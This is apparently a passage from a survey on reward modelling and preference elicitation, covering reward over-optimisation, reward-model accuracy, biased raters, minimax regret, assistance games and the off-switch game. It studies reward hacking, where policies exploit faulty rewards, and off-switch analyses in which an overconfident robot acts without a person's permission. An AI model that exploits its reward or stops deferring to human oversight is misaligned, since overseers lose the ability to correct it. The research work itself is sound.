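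A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, each response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for any one prompt. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the average improvement over the starting policy is at most about

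σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

The log(pM) term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. A policy that knows nothing about any other responses can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that K, which sets how far the policy can drift, should grow at the same rate as log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

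The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results, a better fit than the theory alone predicts, because real reward models learn general features that apply to responses they have never seen. However, both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with another reward model, so neither measured how people's judgements of the responses changed as optimisation continued.

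### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it prefers the better response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Scores on this test correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. They were also a helpful guide for reinforcement learning, but the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best one to train with, because results could drop considerably when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models.

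The evidence is weaker for judgements that depend on individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measured the correlation between three benchmarks' rankings of reward models and the performance of policies that use those models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The paper's own benchmark reached 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while the two older ones ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The new benchmark scored above 0.9, however, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

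Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model in two ways. A model may rank nearly all pairs correctly and still badly overrate a rare response. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a model may also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards responses that score better than its others, so the policy changes slowly when its usual responses have almost the same score.

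They measure this by the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (variance)^(1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. For a simplified kind of policy, Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model can succeed if it gives a high score to one excellent response and ranks the rest badly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because its scores were more spread out.

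A reward model's scores may be spread out for one language model's responses but nearly equal for another's. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, consistent with what Malik and colleagues found. Slow training is less serious than over-optimisation because the policy stays close to where it started, but an accuracy test can't detect either problem.

### Raters who are slightly wrong

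A developer who keeps asking for comparisons during training can find errors that a fixed dataset would miss. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this helps when the answers are biased. In each of T rounds, a learner tries a policy, and m sources, such as raters or automated judges, compare the result with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's result may differ from the correct one, but these differences add up to at most ω (omega) over all rounds. Regret is the total shortfall in the correct probability of beating the reference.

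If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, the method of Shi and colleagues has a regret of at most on the order of

√(T/m) + ω

apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of features in the reward. No method can guarantee a regret of a lower order than the larger of the two terms. More sources reduce the first term, since their random errors average out, but do nothing about the second, since all the sources may share the same bias.

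The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two cases that produce identical feedback but differ in which action is better. Suppose T is 10,000 and ω is 50. One of two actions beats the reference 50.5% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source reports a 50–50 split for both. The sources are off by at most 0.005 per round, so their total error stays within the limit of 50. The learner can't tell which action is better, so in at least one of the two cases it chooses the worse one at least half the time on average, for a total loss of at least 25.

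A learner that treats all answers as unbiased can have much larger regret, on the order of ω√T. With the same numbers and four sources, that is 5,000, compared with 50 + 50 = 100 for the method that allows for bias. The naive learner underestimates the uncertainty in its biased estimate and keeps acting on it. The method that allows for bias gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are still uncertain and a biased answer could do the most damage.

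These results are more reassuring than those for fixed datasets, because a small average bias causes only a small average loss, apart from the factor for features. But the learner has to know an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee can fail if that limit is too low. If raters have a constant bias, ω grows in proportion to T and the average regret may never approach zero. If the learner doesn't know how its actions affect the environment, the bound has another term that more raters can't reduce.

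### Repairing a faulty reward

Training a policy on a faulty reward is also a quick way to find the fault. In the earlier example, the bad response appears in only about one in 500 random pairs. But a policy trained to maximise the score gives that response every time, so the first comparison with an ordinary response is likely to expose the error.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this into a procedure. A person writes a reward function, which may have loopholes. For example, rewarding high average speed in traffic can lead a program to block the ramps onto a motorway. The procedure trains a policy on this reward, and people compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. The procedure uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the original reward, then trains a new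 policy on the corrected reward and repeats.

Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the procedure favours small, targeted ones. If the original reward ranked two trajectories correctly, the procedure favours leaving both scores unchanged. If the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the worse trajectory's score over raising the better one's. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common fault. This preference fades over time, so the procedure can still learn when the original reward has other faults.

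On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the procedure matched or outperformed both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of modifying the original, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the regret of a variant that explores more widely. The bound applies in a simple setting where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it matches the bound for an earlier method up to a constant factor.

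A simulated rater that followed the Bradley–Terry model made the comparisons in these experiments. A real rater who doesn't notice what is wrong with a response can't help correct its score. The procedure also has to let a policy exploit the faulty reward before anyone can repair it. This does no harm in a traffic simulator, but on a real motorway the policy would block the ramps before a rater made the first comparison.

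## Acting well while the preference stays uncertain

A program that trains a policy on one estimated reward treats that estimate as the truth. A program can instead keep track of every preference that is still plausible and choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them.

Suppose a program is booking Ana a day out in Cardiff. It has determined that she loves either the sea or museums, but not which. The table shows what three outings would be worth to her.

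| | If she loves the sea | If she loves museums | Worst regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat trip | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Museum tour | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Food tour | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The food tour has the lowest worst-case regret and the highest average value. But a program that guessed one preference and acted on it would never book the tour, because it isn't the best outing under either preference.

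If Ana answers a question that reveals which outing she prefers, the program can book that one and she gets 10 instead of 7, so the question is worth 3. If the time and annoyance of answering would outweigh that gain, the program should book the food tour without asking.

The question is worth less if the program already has a good idea of the answer. If there is a 90% chance that Ana loves the sea, the boat trip is worth 9 on average, so knowing for sure would add only 1. The question is also worth less if her answer might be wrong. At equal odds, if her answer is right 80% of the time, following it is worth 8 on average, which is 1 more than the food tour, so the question is worth 1. If her answer is right only 70% of the time, following it is worth 7 on average, the same as the food tour, so the question is worth nothing.

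### Asking until the possible loss is small

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use worst regret both to choose an option and to decide when to stop asking. Their program keeps every utility function that fits the answers so far. An option's worst regret is the most that any other option could beat it by under any of these functions. The program recommends the option with the lowest worst regret, called the minimax-regret choice.

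For example, suppose a program is choosing a hotel for Ana. It knows only that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the castle hotel is worth between 60 and 90 to her, the harbour hotel between 50 and 80, and the station hotel between 20 and 55. If it books the castle, the worst case is that the castle is worth 60 and the harbour 80, a regret of 20. If it books the harbour, the worst case is that the harbour is worth 50 and the castle 90, a regret of 40. The castle is therefore the better choice for now.

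The station hotel's value is the most uncertain, but asking about it would be useless because even at 55 the hotel would be worse than the castle. The program should ask about the castle or its strongest rival. It might ask whether the harbour hotel is worth more than 65, which it can phrase as a choice between that hotel and a gamble. If Ana says no, the castle's worst-case regret falls to 65 − 60 = 5. If a loss of 5 is acceptable, the program can stop, even though how much she likes the castle is still largely uncertain. If she says yes, it has to keep asking.

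Boutilier and colleagues found that always asking the question that halves the widest range gives the best theoretical guarantees, but asking about the current choice and its rival works much better in practice.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends the method to policies that take many steps. Regan and Boutilier tested it on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 situations and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 targeted yes-or-no questions reduced the worst regret to zero. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but it took the remaining questions to prove this.

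At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. When the program always halved the widest range, it reduced the total width to 16%, but its worst regret fell more slowly.

The method guarantees that no other option is better than the recommended one by more than the reported worst regret. This holds only if the true utility function is in the set, so the initial ranges and every answer must be correct. The calculations can also be slow. Regan and Boutilier could find the exact minimax-regret policy only for small problems, though an approximation worked well. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) shows that choosing all the questions in advance to minimise worst regret is generally NP-hard when the options are discrete.

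Under minimax regret, adding an option that the program doesn't choose can also change which of the others it prefers, an oddity that Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Ana could also go diving in an aquarium, which is worth −5 to her if she loves the sea and 18 if she loves museums. The food tour's worst regret rises to 18 − 7 = 11, while the museum tour's stays at 10. The program then switches from the food tour to the museum tour, although it rejects the aquarium, whose worst regret is 15.

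### Using probabilities to choose questions

Minimax regret doesn't take into account how likely each preference is. Even if there were a 99% chance that Ana loved the sea, a program that minimised worst-case regret would book the food tour, worth 7, rather than a boat trip worth 9.9 on average. A Bayesian program instead gives each preference a probability, updates the probabilities after every answer, and chooses the option with the highest average utility.

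Such a program can choose the question with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = average utility of the best choice after hearing the answer − average utility of the best choice now

This can't be negative if the probabilities are right, because the program can always ignore the answer. But calculating it means working out the best choice after every possible answer, so many programs choose the question that is expected to reduce their uncertainty most. The two criteria can disagree. If Ana is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, asking which she prefers gives the program as much information as asking about the sea and museums, but it doesn't help the program choose an outing.

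A Bayesian program gets the best average result if its starting probabilities and its model of Ana's mistakes are correct, but it doesn't limit the loss in any particular case. Boutilier and colleagues report that this has caused disputes with companies that use such tools for purchasing, because the companies want a guarantee that they aren't missing possible savings. They also argue that realistic probabilities for a wide range of users are hard to obtain. When probabilities are available, the worst regret is still an upper limit on the expected loss.

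### Learning from other people's preferences

Records of other people's preferences can supply the starting probabilities. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in Pep, a system that asks a new user a few questions before a language model answers a request. Each request has 20 to 30 features that a user might care about, such as tone or technical detail, but a typical user cares about only two to four.

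Pep first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about one feature at a time, choosing questions whose answers should reveal the most about the user's whole profile. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, Pep raises its estimate that they want formal definitions. After five questions, it predicts the full profile and passes it to the language model.

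Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with 100 problems in each field and 50 simulated users per problem. GPT-4.1 judged how well each reply matched the user's preferences. On their scale, 0% is a generic reply and 100% is a reply written with full knowledge of the user's profile. Pep, which has about 10,000 parameters, averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning.

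According to the abstract, Pep needed 3 to 5 times fewer interactions, but the results by field range from 2.5 times fewer in mathematics to 7 times fewer in medicine. In the other two fields, the reinforcement learning model did worse after 15 questions than Pep did after one.

Most of Pep's score comes from knowing what people usually want. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored 75.5% on average, with a range of 72% to 82%, and beat reinforcement learning in three of the four fields. Pep's five questions closed about 24% of the gap between that system's score and the score with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Random questions closed 21% when Pep used the same learned correlations, so choosing questions carefully saved about one question per user.

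These results assume that the system has a list of the relevant features and complete profiles from similar people. The simulated users also answered accurately, which real users may not. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when leading language models tried to ask about preferences, 29% of the attempts made their replies worse than generic ones. In theory, asking a question never has negative value, but a system can still misuse the answer.

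### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

A person's earlier behaviour can also provide starting probabilities, but it may be misleading about things the person wasn't paying attention to. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee who keeps the cup away from a laptop but forgets to keep it away from people. A standard method would infer that distance from people hardly matters, and the robot would waste its first questions correcting this mistake.

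Their robot first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps its estimates for the first group, discards what it inferred about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, choosing the pairs that should reduce its uncertainty most. The two movements in a pair mostly differ in the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

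In simulations of two robot tasks, this approach earned 13% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11% more after ten. The largest improvement was 31%, after four questions in one version of a task. In a study with 12 people, both the revised starting probabilities and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

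In the human study, the researchers told the robot which features the person had neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them itself. In the simulations, the robot started at a disadvantage when it wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected. Explanations could also become harmful after several questions. If people think only about their distance from the cup, their answers don't show how they would weigh that distance against the laptop's safety.

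### Assistance games

In the methods so far, the program asks questions and the person answers them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and a robot as players in a game, now often called an assistance game. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players are rewarded according to it. The robot's goal is always to get the person what she wants, and it learns what that is by watching her. If it sees her make coffee, it learns to get coffee for her, not for itself.

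Because the person and the robot share a goal, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, she values each paperclip at θ (theta) and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52.

If the person ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.04 to her. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. But if they both understand that making one of each means she values them almost equally, she can make one of each, worth 1, and the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on what she makes herself and gains 3.2 on what the robot makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the behaviour that is best for a person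 acting alone isn't the best way to teach a robot.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the best pair of policies for the human and the robot can depend only on the current situation and the robot's probabilities for the possible rewards, not the full history. This makes finding the best pair exponentially easier than in cooperative games where each player has private observations, although it can still be very hard.

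The best pair of policies maximises the person's expected reward, but the game assumes that the person knows her own reward function and that it never changes. It also assumes that both players start with the same probabilities for it and can agree in advance how to interpret each other's actions. Someone who constructs her preferences as she goes, or whose preferences the robot can change, doesn't fit this model.

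### When a robot has a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should act. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, letting her decide is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is 4 more than acting immediately, for the same reason that Ana's answer had value.

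The robot's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is and how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 95% sure the plan is worth 10. Acting is now worth 9.1. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth about 8.5, so the robot acts without her permission. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds this pattern in a more general model and adds that a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be much use.

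### Pessimistic reward estimates

A developer who trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons can't ask more questions. The developer can limit over-optimisation by using a pessimistic reward estimate, which scores each response at the bottom of its plausible range of rewards. Responses unlike those in the data have wide ranges, so they get low scores.

Suppose the data show that an ordinary response has a reward between 0.8 and 1.2. A rare response has an estimated reward of 5, but its true reward could be anywhere from −6 to 16. A policy that maximises the estimate gives the rare response, while one that maximises the pessimistic score gives the ordinary one.

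If every range contains the true reward, then for any alternative response X,

true reward of the chosen response ≥ bottom of its range ≥ bottom of X's range ≥ true reward of X − width of X's range

The chosen response is therefore at most 0.4 worse than any alternative whose range is 0.4 wide. If the rare response is truly worth 16, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 22. Pessimism protects the developer from responses that the data cover poorly, but it also keeps the developer from finding out that one of them is excellent. In RLHF, the ranges must describe rewards relative to a reference response, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

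Pessimism can also be too cautious when every option is bad in the worst case. Suppose a concert is worth 10 to Ana if she likes the band and 0 if she doesn't, while staying in is worth 1 either way. A pessimistic program keeps her in because the concert could be worth 0. A program that minimises worst-case regret books the concert, because going out could leave her at most 1 worse off than staying in, while staying in could leave her 9 worse off than going out.

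In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, policies that minimised worst regret had much lower true regret than pessimistic ones. After the first few questions, they even had higher worst-case values, because the program had asked more useful questions. In a second test, the program had to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 possible combinations of situation and action. The regret-based method asked questions about 12% of them and the pessimistic one about 68%. The program could ask questions in these tests, so the results don't show which method is better for a fixed dataset.

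### When the true preference is outside the set

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees depend on the assumed set of preferences and the model of the person. If either is wrong, a program can come to assign high probability to a false conclusion and stop checking for evidence against it.

Suppose Ana doesn't love the sea or museums. A boat trip is worth 5 to her, a museum tour 4 and a food tour 7. The program still assumes that she loves one or the other and chooses her favourite 80% of the time. It looks at 100 of her past choices and finds that she took the boat 60 times and went to a museum 40 times. Under its model, each choice multiplies the odds by four in one direction or the other, so the 20 extra boat trips make the odds

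4²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000,000,000 to 1

that she loves the sea. The program books the boat trip and calculates that asking her would be worth almost nothing. A robot in the off-switch game that reached this level of confidence would have little reason to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

A single wrong answer can have the same effect on a program that minimises worst regret. Suppose the harbour hotel is worth 78 to Ana, but she mistakenly says that it isn't worth more than 65. The program books the castle and reports a worst regret of 5, although the true regret could be 18. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) criticises minimax regret for this reason.

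### Checking the fit and widening the set

A program can often detect that none of its candidate preferences fits the person's choices. If Ana loved the sea and chose correctly 80% of the time, she would take about 80 boat trips in 100 choices, with a standard deviation of 4. Her 60 trips are five standard deviations below that, and even further from the 20 expected of someone who loves museums. The program reached certainty only because it compared two bad explanations with each other and never checked whether either was plausible. Merker and colleagues cite earlier work on robots that make this check and flag behaviour they can't explain.

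Another test is to predict answers that the program hasn't used. After learning weights for the transplant system's six objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each of their 26 participants ten extra random questions. The learned utilities predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding cases that participants called too close to judge. The 80% rose to 94% when the researchers also forgave errors where the options differed by at most 0.1 in utility. Most of the errors therefore involved options with similar utilities, which suggests that a weighted sum fits these people's answers fairly well.

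The researchers also gave language models 13 participants' written explanations. The best model predicted 79% of these participants' answers, compared with 82% for the weighted sum, so the explanations didn't reveal a better rule. But the questions described the transplant system by only six objectives, so if a participant cared about something else, her answers might not show it.

A good fit therefore doesn't establish that a policy is good. The researchers' allocation policy achieved 95% of the best possible value under the participants' average weights, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Those figures measure how well each policy serves the learned utility, and they would be the same if the objectives left out something important.

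If a program finds a poor fit, it can keep more candidate weights. Escamocher and colleagues do this by counting how many mistakes a person must have made if a given set of weights were correct. Their program keeps all the weights whose count is within a chosen margin of the lowest count. With a margin of one, a single mistake can't exclude the true weights, as long as they are among the candidates.

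Asking more questions still rules out false weights. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time, and a false candidate disagrees with the true weights on 20 of the questions. On average, the false candidate will have 16 more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A program with a small margin will therefore almost certainly discard it. As with repeated questions, this fails if the person makes the same mistake every time.

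Widening the set also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the program allows that Ana might hate food tours, in which case a food tour would be worth 0 to her and either of the other outings would be worth 7. The food tour still has the lowest worst regret, but that regret is now 7 instead of 3. A question can reduce it again if her answer distinguishes the new possibility from the old ones. If the set includes every reward function and every way of making mistakes, no answer can do this, and Armstrong and Mindermann's lower limit on the worst regret applies.
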